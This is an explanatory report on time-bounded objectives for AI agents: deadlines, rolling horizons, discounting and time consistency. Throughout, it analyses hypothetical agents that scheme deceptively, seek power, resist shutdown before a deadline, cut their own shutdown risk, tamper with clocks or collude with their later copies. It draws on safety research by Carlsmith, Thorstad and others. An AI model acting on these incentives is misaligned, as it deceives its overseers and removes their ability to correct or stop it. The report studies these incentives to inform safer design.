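# Rolling horizons, fixed deadlines and clock manipulation in time-bounded AI objectives

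## How an agent's goal assigns weight to different times

A time-bounded objective for an artificial agent gives weight to what happens within some period and little or none to what happens outside it. Economists have studied such weightings since 1937, when Paul Samuelson proposed valuing a plan as a weighted sum of its benefits, with earlier benefits usually counting for more. AI safety researchers are also interested in them because an agent that does not value the distant future has less to gain from plans that produce benefits only then.

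A designer can bound a goal in time in three main ways. A fixed-deadline goal counts what happens up to a set time and nothing after it. A rolling-horizon goal counts only a fixed number of steps ahead of the current moment, so its end keeps moving forward. A discounted goal counts everything, but reduces its weight by a constant factor for each step of delay. For an agent that makes a single plan and never reconsiders it, a deadline ten steps away is equivalent to a window ten steps long. If the agent decides again at step two, the goals differ, because the window still covers the next ten steps while the deadline is closer.

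### Rewards, policies and time weights

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) sets out a model general enough for all three. At each discrete step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history it may face. In the paper's example, a diner chooses pizza or pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row. The reward for tonight's pizza depends on last night's dinner, so a good policy for this diner has to depend on the history.

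Reward here means the number the agent's own goal assigns to what happens at one step. In machine learning, the word also means the signal a training process gives a system, but the system need not learn to pursue that signal. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum essay on short-sighted agents, distinguishes the two by using "utility" only for whatever the agent is internally trying to maximise.

A policy and an environment together fix an expected reward for each future step: the average over all the histories that might arise, with likelier histories counting for more. The simplest goal adds these up into an expected total reward. For an agent that may run for ever that sum can be infinite, and it treats a reward a million steps away as equal to one now. Time weights deal with both difficulties. The time weight d(k,t) is how much the agent deciding at step k counts a reward at step t. Writing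 R(t) for the expected reward at step t under some policy, the agent at step k looks for the policy with the largest value of

d(k,k)·R(k) + d(k,k+1)·R(k+1) + d(k,k+2)·R(k+2) + …

The weights fit in a table with one row for each moment of decision and one column for each moment of reward. (Lattimore and Hutter lay the same numbers out the other way round, with a column for each decision.) Take an agent that lives for three steps, counts the present step in full and the next step at half, and ignores anything further off:

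| | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding at step 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deciding at step 2 | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deciding at step 3 | – | – | 1 |

The dashes mark past rewards, which the agent can no longer affect. Suppose a steady policy yields 0.4 at every step, and a patient one yields 0, then 0.6, then 1. With equal weights, the patient policy scores 1.6 and the steady one 1.2. With the weights in the top row, the steady policy scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the patient one only 0.3, because the agent deciding at step 1 gives zero weight to step 3, when the reward of 1 arrives.

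Only the proportions within a row affect how the agent ranks policies, so a top row of 2, 1, 0 would give the same ranking as 1, 0.5, 0. The definition doesn't require any relationship between rows. For example, the agent in the table gives step 3 no weight when it decides at step 1 and half weight when it decides at step 2, even though nothing about step 3 has changed.

In the extreme case, every row has a 1 for the present step and zeros everywhere else. *Agent Design Space*, a textbook chapter, calls an agent "greedy" or "myopic" if it looks only one step ahead, and contrasts it with planners that look ahead a fixed number of stages, such as a doctor who has time for one test before treatment. This classification concerns how far ahead an agent looks. Time weights describe how much it cares about outcomes at different times, so an agent might value the next century and still be able to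 plan only two moves ahead.

### Why a short horizon looks safer

The usual reason for expecting capable agents to seek power, whatever else they want, is that money, computers, information and freedom from interference help with many goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this idea by modelling an agent with randomly drawn final goals that makes choices in a decision tree. Tarsney concludes that the claim is at least partly true but may predict less than its advocates hope, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power.

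An agent usually has to use some of its steps to acquire power and benefits from it only afterwards. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) accordingly treat long-term planning as the source of danger. They argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, that testing is unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones, and that the law should forbid developers to build them. If the incentive comes from planning far ahead, a goal that ends early might remove it.

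*Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, examines how time preferences could limit deception by an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Deception takes time because the oracle has to conceive a scheme, then carry it out while giving up some present reward, before it benefits. The post proposes a utility function that drops to zero at a set time and stays there. If the drop comes before the scheme would benefit the oracle, the scheme is worthless to it. The post adds that the oracle might even disclose the scheme if doing so earned a near-term reward.

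In a made-up example, honest work brings a reward of 0.5 per step, while a scheme brings 0.3 per step during twenty steps of preparation and 1 per step after that. The agent loses 4 in reward while preparing and needs eight more steps to make it up, so the scheme brings less than honest work under any deadline shorter than 28 steps. An agent with the same goal that can prepare in two steps loses only 0.4 and is ahead by the end of the third step.

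A horizon is safe only if it is shorter than the agent's fastest profitable scheme. This is a basic limit of time-bounded objectives, because the length of that scheme depends on the agent's abilities, which the designer may not know. A very capable system might do great harm within hours. Shortening the horizon further helps, but it also rules out useful plans that need the same few hours.

Giving the future zero weight may also fail to make an agent act short-sightedly. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A truly short-sighted agent should press it every time. Refraining resembles deception in that the agent gives up reward now for more later. But the agent may refrain if it reasons that its predecessors think exactly as it does, since each gets −9 if all of them press and 0 if all refrain. Or suppose the penalty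 falls on every step after the thousandth and the agent does not know which step it is in. Once it puts more than a 10% chance on being past the thousandth, refraining is the better choice for the present step alone. *Open Problems with Myopia* also notes that an agent can pursue the goal "do not press the button" one step at a time.

The first two cases both depend on the agent reasoning in particular ways, and it is an open question whether training produces that reasoning. One commenter on the essay expects training that rewards individual actions to teach agents to cheat their counterparts at other steps, while selection among whole policies could favour collusion. The same question arises when an owner relaunches a one-day trading agent every morning. Today's copy has no stake in how tomorrow's does and a strong incentive to use up whatever yesterday's left. But if the developer keeps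 the policy with the best daily return over a hundred days, the developer may end up with one that leaves good positions for its next copy.

Developers also do not write goals directly into present systems, but train them and hope that the intended goal forms. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether models might feign good behaviour in training to gain power, defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. A model may come to care about consequences after that period, which Carlsmith calls having a beyond-episode goal. Training on short episodes is therefore weak evidence that a model's goal has a short horizon.

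Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, remarks that goals which look at most one time step ahead are often corrigible, meaning that they give the agent no incentive to avoid legitimate changes to its goal or a legitimate shutdown, but that they perform worse. Both effects arise because the agent gains nothing from preparing for later steps, whether by disabling an off switch or in any other way. Hudson's remedy keeps the one-step goal but rewards each action according to its predicted long-run value. On its own, this change would bring back the incentive to resist updates, because protecting the goal has long-run value and the agent would now be rewarded for it immediately. Hudson avoids this by scoring every action as if the agent could refuse updates without penalty, then adding a small bonus for accepting them. An agent's incentives therefore depend on what its rewards measure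 as well as on how its goal weights different times.

Careful supervision might recover some of the lost performance. Carlsmith imagines asking an AI that cares only about the reward for each step it suggests to find a legal and ethical way to make a billion dollars by the end of next year. If the person can recognise a good next step, even without being able to think of one, the AI gets the most immediate reward by suggesting steps that really do lead to the billion dollars. Carlsmith acknowledges four worries about relying on this approach. People may be unable to check the steps that matter most, developers may lack the control over goals that the scheme needs, someone could fairly easily turn the system into a long-range optimiser, and rivals who train long-range optimisers directly may get better results. The first seems the most serious, because safety then depends on the person checking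 the steps, and the short horizon only makes that checking possible.

Carlsmith's discussion also brings out a drawback that the forum proposal does not mention. A laboratory that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse help with a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for a decade. An agent that gives no weight to the next decade has no motive to seize power for use in that decade, but it also has no motive of its own to avoid causing harm then, so someone else has to guard against that harm.

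### A deadline in the goal and a limit on the agent

A designer who wants an agent to finish at time T can either write T into the goal, so that every weight after T is zero, or leave the goal unchanged and switch the agent off at T. An agent with the deadline in its goal has nothing left to pursue after T, even if nobody switches it off, whereas an agent without one still has a goal to pursue when it is switched off.

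*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows how an agent's best behavior depends on when its goal ends. Its smallest example has two states. The agent can stay in the first for no reward, or jump to the second for a reward of 1, after which it receives a reward of −1 at every step and cannot leave. If the goal ends at T, the best policy is to wait until the last step and jump. If the goal extends two steps further, the same jump gives a total reward of −1.

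They found the same pattern in a simulated hopping robot. An agent that knew its remaining time, and whose goal ended with the episode, learned to throw itself forward and fall in the final moments, which gained it some distance. They trained another agent in episodes of only 200 steps, but with a learning rule that added the estimated value of carrying on at each cut-off. They designed this rule so that the cut-offs would not give the agent a goal that ended at 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

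The distinction matters most for shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can affect how likely someone is to press its off button. The theorem needs six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it does not mind tampering with the button as such. Under all six, an agent that prefers what it expects if nobody presses the button to what it expects if somebody does will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed.

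A time limit imposed from outside is a scheduled press of the shutdown button, so the theorem applies to any agent that still counts rewards after T. If the agent's weights are zero from T onward, it values running and being off equally from then on, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to resist shutdown at T. The theorem does give a reason to expect resistance before T, because an agent stopped with ten steps left loses ten steps of reward. A deadline in the goal therefore makes the agent indifferent to shutdown at the deadline but doesn't help if someone needs to stop it in an emergency mid-task.

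Thorstad doubts that arguments of this kind justify much alarm without further premises. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked, which suggests that an agent's preferences can depend on whether someone has made a request. An agent like this might accept an outside limit even if its goal contained no deadline. Whether training can reliably produce such an agent is a separate problem from the choice of time weights.

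A designer who does put the deadline in the goal must still ask which of the three weightings lets an agent keep to its own plans, and whether an agent that expects its later self to disagree with those plans would rewrite its goal to prevent this. The designer must also ask what the agent will do when it cannot be sure that the deadline has passed. The agent may also gain by altering the clock or getting the deadline moved, and how AI systems have treated their timers is an empirical question. Finally, the designer must decide whether to define the deadline by steps, computation, a clock reading, or an event in the outside world.

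## Fixed deadlines, rolling horizons and discounting compared

The three main ways of bounding a goal in time differ only in their time weights. For an agent deciding at step k, a reward at step t, now or later, has the following weight:

- Fixed-deadline goal: d(k,t) = 1 if t ≤ T, and 0 if t > T.
- Rolling-horizon goal: d(k,t) = 1 for the H steps from k to k + H − 1, and 0 after them.
- Discounted goal: d(k,t) = γ^(t−k), where γ lies between 0 and 1.

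Lattimore and Hutter call these fixed lifetime, constant horizon and geometric discounting. The names vary confusingly between fields. For example, *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) uses "fixed-horizon" for a sum of rewards over a set number of steps from the present, which is a rolling horizon.

With T = 5, H = 2 and γ = 0.9, the three objectives give different weights to a reward due at step 6. Under the fixed deadline, its weight is 0 no matter when the agent decides. Under the two-step rolling window, its weight is 0 through step 4 and 1 from step 5. Under discounting, its weight is 0.59 at step 1 and grows by a ninth each step until it reaches 1 at step 6.

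An agent with a fixed deadline must know the deadline and the current time, or at least how much time remains. The rolling-horizon and discounting weights depend only on the delay t − k, so an agent can apply them without knowing the current time. Lattimore and Hutter count having to know the lifetime beforehand as a drawback of fixed deadlines. A designer may not know the lifetime because, as Hutter (2006) notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it does.

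Pardo and colleagues show that an agent with a deadline can waste moves when it has no information about the time. They trained agents on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where each move carried a penalty of 1 and every episode ended after three steps. The agent that received the remaining time as an input went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed put. Without that input, the agent always set off for the nearest goal and incurred penalties even when it could not arrive in time.

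Knowing the time also changes how much risk an agent should take. In another of their tasks, a car has to reach an exit. At each step it can stay in a queue, which moves it forward one place with a 50% chance, or overtake, which moves it forward one place with an 80% chance but carries a 10% chance of a crash that ends the attempt. If the car is one place from the exit with two steps left, its best plan is to queue first and overtake only if that fails. This plan succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once. With one step left, the car should overtake. A deadline can therefore make an agent take more risk near the end, even if its goal and surroundings stay the same.

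### The waiting problem

A small problem adapted from Lattimore and Hutter brings out the differences. At each step t the agent may stop and collect a reward of t/(t+1), or wait. It can collect only once. The reward on offer rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, getting ever closer to 1 without reaching it. An agent at step 1 values the possible stopping times as follows:

| Stop at step | Reward collected | Value with deadline T = 5 | Value with window H = 2 | Value with γ = 0.9 |
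|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6075 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.547 |
| 6 | 6/7 | 0 | 0 | 0.506 |

With the deadline, the agent waits until step 5 and collects 5/6. Waiting is not penalized until the deadline passes, so the agent takes the last and largest reward that counts.

With γ = 0.9, the agent stops at step 3 and collects a reward of 3/4. Waiting one more step raises the reward from t/(t+1) to (t+1)/(t+2) but multiplies it by γ, so waiting is better only while γ exceeds 1 − 1/(t+1)². This threshold is 0.889 at step 2 and 0.9375 at step 3, the first step where it is above 0.9. A more patient agent with γ = 0.999 would wait until step 31 and collect 31/32.

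With the two-step window, the agent at step 1 can compare only stopping now for 1/2 with stopping at step 2 for 2/3, so it plans to stop at step 2. By then its window will also cover step 3. The next section describes what it does then.

Without any time limit or discount, the problem has no best solution, because waiting one more step always gives a larger reward. In Hutter's near-identical example, an agent with a lifetime of m steps should wait until step m to collect its reward. As m grows without limit, the agent waits forever and collects nothing, although it could have had a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

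In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a longer treatment of idealised agents, Hutter sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy" and gives a second example. An agent that works for √l consecutive days may then take l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. If it will live for 110 days, its best plan is to work for the first 10 and rest for the remaining 100. Repeatedly working two days and then resting for four would give it only about 73 days of holiday. The longer the lifetime, the longer the initial stretch of work, and an agent with an infinite lifetime never rests. Averaging the rewards instead of adding them does not solve the problem, because no finite run of bad choices changes the average over an infinite lifetime.

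Some bound on the future is thus useful even to a designer who has no interest in safety. Everitt, Leike and Hutter chose a deadline for that reason in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2018). Their agent's objective counts only what happens up to a fixed step m. They chose a fixed lifetime over a sliding window because a fixed lifetime is time-consistent.

### How each goal treats distant prizes

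An agent that discounts at γ = 0.9 gives a reward 100 steps away a weight of 0.9^100, or about 0.0000266, so a prize of a million at that distance is worth about 27 now. A reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth only 10 to the same agent, so it would give up all of that income for the prize. An agent whose deadline is fifty steps away would give up nothing for the prize, even if it were a trillion. An agent with a fifty-step rolling window also ignores the prize at first, but values it at the full million once the prize is fewer than fifty steps away.

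Discounting shrinks distant rewards, while a deadline removes them, and the difference matters only if distant rewards can be very large. If no reward can exceed 1, as in Lattimore and Hutter's model, all rewards from 100 steps onward are worth less than 0.0003 in total at γ = 0.9. According to De Asis and colleagues' general bound, leaving out all rewards after h steps changes the total by at most γ^h·R/(1−γ), where R is the largest possible reward. A designer who relies on discounting to make the far future unimportant therefore also relies on a cap on rewards.

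The invented scheme from the previous section gives up 0.2 per step for twenty steps and then gains 0.5 per step over honest work. An agent with a discounted goal and no deadline does better by scheming than by working honestly if γ^20 is more than 2/7, which means a γ above about 0.94, so γ = 0.9 would deter it. But if success brought 5 per step instead of 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 would scheme, whereas a deadline of twenty steps would deter the agent however much success would bring.

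Before it arrives, though, a deadline offers no such protection. An agent whose deadline falls just after the million-point prize values the prize at a million from the start, and is far more willing to sacrifice present reward for it than the agent that values it at 27. A fixed-deadline goal can therefore make an agent very patient while the deadline is far away.

Shortening an agent's horizon can change its choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the agent prefers the left branch for very small and very large values of γ and the right branch for values in between. This can happen if, for example, the left branch gives a reward of 1 at once and 10 after ten steps, and the right branch gives 3 after two steps. The agent then prefers the left branch at γ = 0.2, the right at 0.7 and the left again at 0.95. Deadlines after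 one, five and twelve steps would produce the same sequence. If the left branch is the dangerous one, shortening the horizon from twelve steps to five makes the agent safer, but shortening it further to one makes the agent choose the dangerous branch again.

### Effective horizons

According to Hutter, discounting only appears to spare the designer from choosing a cut-off, because most of the weight lies in the near future. He defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which no more than half of the agent's total remaining weight is left. For a goal with discount factor γ, this is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), rounded up, which gives 7 steps for γ = 0.9, 14 for γ = 0.95 and 69 for γ = 0.99.

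The choice of a half is arbitrary. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the remaining share be any small number ε, which gives an effective horizon of log ε / log γ steps. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1%, that is 44 steps. Another common measure, 1/(1−γ), gives 10. The million-point prize lay beyond all three horizons for this agent and still outweighed everything else. An effective horizon describes where the weight is concentrated, but a large enough reward beyond it can still determine what the agent does.

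*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" in an unrelated sense, for a property of a task that bounds how much experience a learning algorithm needs to solve it. This property does not describe how the agent's goal weights the future.

With a deadline, an agent's effective horizon is about half the time remaining and shrinks to zero, while with a rolling window or a discount it stays constant. Hutter is interested in weights that make the horizon grow. If step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)), an agent at step k has half of its remaining weight in the next k steps, so its effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. Hutter finds this attractive because the designer does not have to pick a time scale, and remarks that people of age k seldom plan for much more than the next k years. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu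 Implementation* (2017) also recommends such weights for their growing horizon. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favours weights whose effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

These recommendations come from people asking how an ideal agent can do as well as possible in any environment. For every horizon, some task needs a longer one. Hutter's example is that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. An agent with any fixed discount may also settle permanently on an inferior option because it values further exploration too little. But a horizon that grows with age is the wrong choice for a designer who wants to keep an agent's plans short, because it will eventually exceed any limit that was safe at the start. Theorists also still have uses for bounded horizons. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to time-consistent weights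 that fall faster than a geometric sequence, for which the effective horizon has an upper limit at every age.

One can also read γ as the agent's belief about its chance of survival. Lattimore and Hutter mention that a discount of γ is appropriate for an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens after its death. An agent with γ = 0.9 then behaves like one that expects to last ten steps on average. The two readings lead to the same choices when γ is fixed, but to different ones if the agent can affect its own survival. If γ is part of the goal, living longer does not increase the weight of distant rewards. But if γ represents a real risk of death or shutdown, an agent that cuts the risk from 10% to 1% per step lengthens its effective horizon from 7 steps to 69, so it has a strong incentive to do so. A designer who wants a short horizon should therefore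 put the discount in the goal rather than rely on the agent expecting to die or be shut down soon.

### Combined forms

A goal can have both a discount and a deadline, as in Pardo and colleagues' objective for time-limited tasks, which weights rewards by γ^(t−k) up to T and by 0 after it. The sum is finite even at γ = 1 because it ends at T, but they observe that practitioners commonly keep γ below 1 to favour early rewards. In the waiting problem, an agent with γ = 0.9 stops at step 3 if T = 5, as it would with no deadline, and at step 2 if T = 2.

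Combining a deadline with a discount is safer than using either alone. The deadline excludes every prize after T, however large, and the discount makes the agent less patient before T. With a deadline of 40 steps, the scheme with twenty steps of preparation gains 6 over honest work if there is no discount, but loses about 1.2 if γ = 0.9. However, the agent also becomes less willing to do honest work whose rewards come late.

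De Asis and colleagues similarly discount within a rolling window. Because the window is finite, their sum is well defined for any finite γ.

A designer can also set a chain of deadlines, for example by making the goal count only the current day's rewards. If a day has five steps, an agent deciding at step 4 counts the rewards of steps 4 and 5, and at step 6 it counts those of steps 6 to 10. The period it counts shrinks from five steps to one over each day, then resets to five. In the waiting problem, this agent stops at step 5 for a reward of 5/6, like an agent with a single deadline.

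The chain differs from the single deadline because the goal starts up again the next morning. A chain limits how far ahead the agent cares at any moment, but not how long the agent remains active. It differs from a rolling window because successive days do not overlap. On the evening of the first day, the agent has no preference about the second, so the next morning's agent cannot frustrate anything the earlier one wanted. A rolling-horizon agent does have preferences about the next few steps, and its later selves will weigh those steps differently.

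A chain of days is weakest at the boundaries between them. At the last step of each day, the agent counts only that step's reward, so it gains from any action that yields immediate reward and does its damage after the day ends. Longer days mean fewer boundaries but give the agent more time for a scheme that yields reward before the day ends.

### What a planner searches and what its goal counts

People use "horizon" to mean the period in which outcomes count toward a goal, how far ahead a planner searches before it acts, or the period over which training rewards behaviour. Any of these can be short while the others are long.

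Engineers routinely use a short search to pursue a long-run aim. In receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control and widely used in chemical plants and oil refineries, a controller computes the best plan over a limited period ahead. It carries out only the first part, then solves the problem again from the state it has reached. The rolling horizon limits the controller's search rather than defining its goal. *Receding horizon control with sensor-induced positive semidefinite state penalization* (2026) describes the method as a way to approximate the solution of an infinite-horizon problem, and accordingly compares the controller's cost with the best possible cost over infinite time.

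The controller can serve that purpose because its designers can add a term for what comes after the window. By a standard result, if this term equals the true long-run cost of the state in which the window ends, the controller behaves optimally over the long run. *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control* (Kunisch and Pfeiffer, 2018) shows that, for the class of problems it considers, when the term is only an approximation, the error falls exponentially as the window gets longer.

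The waiting problem shows how the final term works. Suppose the agent's goal is to maximise reward discounted at γ = 0.9, but it can search only two steps ahead. At step 1 it calculates a value of 0.5 for stopping now and 0.6 for stopping at the next step. If it also knows that being free to choose at step 3 is worth 0.75 at that time, it can value waiting through both steps at 0.81 × 0.75 = 0.6075. It therefore waits, and if it repeats the calculation at every step it stops at step 3, as an agent with unlimited foresight would. An agent with a two-step rolling-horizon goal searches the same two steps but assigns zero value to everything beyond them.

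*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a planner of this type. To avoid short-sighted plans, the planner adds a learned estimate of long-term value to the total reward from the first few steps. In one simulated task, searching five steps ahead worked much better than searching one step ahead, earning more reward and triggering the system's safety mechanism less often. Searching nine steps ahead ended up no better than searching five. Once the estimate of long-term value is good enough, a longer search adds little, so the length of the search is a very poor guide to how far into the future the agent's goal reaches.

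Some systems plan with a different discount from the one their designers use to evaluate them. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a planner relying on a learned, imperfect model of the world can exploit the model's mistakes, which matter more the further ahead it plans. Using a smaller γ in the planner limits the harm. The best γ is intermediate and rises as the model becomes more accurate. *POMRL* (2022), which studies planning across many related tasks, finds the same pattern, with a longer best horizon when the learner has more data or better prior knowledge.

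Given these results, short-sighted behaviour does not establish that an agent has a short-term goal. An agent may look only ten steps ahead because it cannot yet predict the eleventh. In that case, it will plan further ahead as it learns, even though its goal has not changed. If its goal instead gives no weight to the eleventh step, it will keep ignoring that step however well it can predict it.

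Some learning algorithms also use sums of reward over a fixed window internally. De Asis and colleagues have an agent learn separate predictions of its total reward over the next step, the next two steps and so on up to H steps, using the prediction for a shorter period to learn each longer one. Because no prediction depends on itself, the method avoids an instability that can make other methods diverge. They present it as a general technique that also applies to tasks that never end. Each window length has its own best policy, since the best action with ten steps to go may differ from the best with nine.

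### Training windows and learned goals

Carlsmith calls the period over which training rewards behaviour the "incentivized episode", and it can be harder to identify than it seems. If a training run starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update to the model reflected anything later, but it may be much shorter. Carlsmith contrasts it with the "intuitive episode", a natural-seeming unit that the developers have chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

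The period that developers call an episode is often the same as the period over which training teaches an agent to maximize reward, but developers can't assume this. In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses every day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving 10 to the next day's agent. Taking the 1 always earns more that day, whatever happened the day before, but in the long run an agent that always gives gets 10 a day, while one that always takes gets 1. Calling a day an episode therefore doesn't settle whether training will teach the agent to ignore the next day.

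According to Carlsmith, whether an agent learns to give to later episodes depends on the training algorithm. In 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, simple agents trained with policy gradients, which directly strengthen actions that brought more reward, learned to take instead. Agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates how much each action is worth, sometimes learned to give, and two of the five that Carlsmith shows did so almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that an agent that usually gives also usually starts an episode with a gift from the previous one, so its average reward for giving looks good even though the algorithm ignores all later episodes. The experiments show that this effect can occur, but not how common it is, since the agents are very simple and Carlsmith admits to not fully understanding the details.

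Selection among models can lengthen the period too. Carlsmith imagines developers training a thousand agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeping the one that does best in the final game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even though each game looked like a separate episode. Language model training, as Carlsmith understands it, also rewards a model for doing computation early that helps it predict later word fragments, so it can be misleading to treat the prediction of a single fragment as an episode.

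A developer who has measured the incentivized episode correctly still does not know the model's goal. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward in training. Training might favor the second because it is simpler, or might fail to remove it even if it performs slightly worse. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected for effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about the very distant future.

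Developers sometimes want a model to pursue a goal that extends beyond its training episodes, as with the hopping robot of Pardo and colleagues. They can reward a model today for decisions they expect to raise a company's profits in five years, without waiting for those profits to arrive. If they judge well, the model that gets the most reward may be one that actually pursues profits in five years.

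Training on short episodes still removes the direct pressure to care about later consequences, so a model that ignores them loses no reward. But the updates to the coin-collecting model depend only on the first ten minutes, so they would not correct a model that cared about what happens afterwards. Observing the model in training may not reveal which goal it has either, if collecting coins within ten minutes and collecting them over a longer period lead to the same actions there. To tell the two goals apart, a tester would have to offer the model a choice between fewer coins now and more coins after the ten minutes.

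## Why a rolling horizon makes an agent change its plans

In the waiting problem, stopping at step t brings a reward of t/(t+1). An agent with a two-step window plans at step 1 to stop at step 2. At step 2, the window also covers step 3, where stopping would bring 3/4 instead of 2/3, so the agent decides to wait. At step 3 it compares 3/4 with 4/5 and waits again. The next reward is always slightly larger and always inside the window, so the agent keeps postponing its stop by one step and never collects a reward.

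The agent changes its plan without learning anything new. At step 1 it already knew what step 3 would offer, but gave it no weight. A longer window does not prevent this. An agent with a 1,000-step window always plans to stop 999 steps later, so it never stops. It ends up with less than an agent with a one-step window, which takes 1/2 at once. The agent with a deadline and the agent with a discount face the same rising rewards but carry out their original plans.

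### What time consistency requires

In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, the journal version of their earlier paper, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) call time weights time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent's best policies are the same whichever step's weights are used to judge them. An agent with such weights never has a reason to depart from its earlier plan. It can still react to surprises, because a policy gives an action for every history.

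This definition is demanding because it requires consistency "in every environment". Inconsistent weights may cause no trouble in most environments, but they fail the definition if two selves rank the policies differently in even one.

Their main theorem gives a simple criterion. Weights are time-consistent exactly when, for every step k, there is a positive number α such that

d(k,t) = α·d(1,t) for every step t from k onward.

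In the table of weights, each later row must be a multiple of the first row over the steps that remain.

Such weights are consistent because only the proportions within a row affect how the agent ranks policies.

To prove the converse, Lattimore and Hutter give the agent a choice at step k between a reward of r at step t₁ and a reward of 1 at a later step t₂. By the weights of step 1, the earlier reward is better if r is greater than d(1,t₂)/d(1,t₁). By the weights of step k, it is better if r is greater than d(k,t₂)/d(k,t₁). If row k is not a multiple of row 1, these two ratios differ for some pair of dates. Setting r halfway between them then produces a choice on which the agent at step 1 and the agent at step k disagree. (If r comes out above 1, the largest reward in the model, one can shrink both rewards in proportion.)

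Zero weights need separate treatment because division by zero is undefined. Suppose one row gives step t a weight of zero, the other gives it a positive weight, and the agent must choose between a reward at step t and nothing. The reward is strictly better under the row with the positive weight, but the two options are equally good under the row with the zero weight. "Nothing" is therefore a best choice under only one row, which violates the definition.

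The three-step agent from the start of the report, which counts the present step in full and the next at half, shows how the construction works. At step 1, it gives step 2 a weight of 0.5 and step 3 a weight of 0. At step 2, those weights become 1 and 0.5. The ratios of step 3's weight to step 2's are therefore 0 and 0.5, so r = 0.25. Given a choice between 0.25 at step 2 and 1 at step 3, the agent prefers the 0.25 if it decides at step 1 and the 1 if it decides at step 2.

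### The criterion applied to the three goals

The table compares how each goal weights steps 2, 3 and 4 when the agent decides at step 1 and when it decides at step 2, with T = 3, H = 2 and γ = 0.9.

| Goal | Weights at step 1 | Weights at step 2 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Rolling horizon | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
| Discounted | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 1.11 |

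A fixed deadline is consistent because the dates that count stay the same as time passes. Discounting is consistent because each step of waiting multiplies every remaining weight by the same factor, 1/γ, so row k is 1/γ^(k−1) times row 1. A rolling horizon is inconsistent because the weight on step 3 changes from 0 to 1, which rescaling the earlier weights cannot produce.

By the theorem, the only way to get consistent weights is to choose a first row, which can be anything, and keep it for every later decision, apart from rescaling. A discount that stops at a fixed deadline is therefore consistent, but a discount inside a rolling window is not. Hutter's weights of 1/(t(t+1)) are also consistent, even though the agent's effective horizon grows as it ages, because each weight depends on the date t and not on how far away that date is.

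A fixed end date does not by itself stop an agent from changing its plans, because the relative weights of the dates before it must also stay the same as time passes. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) gives the example of a smoker with a known lifetime who must choose when to quit. The cost of quitting grows by a factor of e^(1/2) per unit of time, and a smoker who never quits incurs the full cost at death. The smoker weights a cost n units ahead at 1/(1+n). Under those weights, the best time to quit is always one unit from now, until only one unit of life remains and the best plan is not to quit at all. With a lifetime of ten units, the smoker never quits and incurs about 148 times the cost of quitting at the start.

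### Strotz's result on discounting by delay

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who divides a fixed stock of goods over a period will stick to the plan that looked best at the beginning. His answer depends on why the person gives a future date a particular weight. If someone looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, the weight of that date stays the same as it approaches. If the weight depends on how far away 26 September is, it changes every day. A rolling window weights dates by how far away they are, unlike a fixed deadline, which weights them by their place on the calendar.

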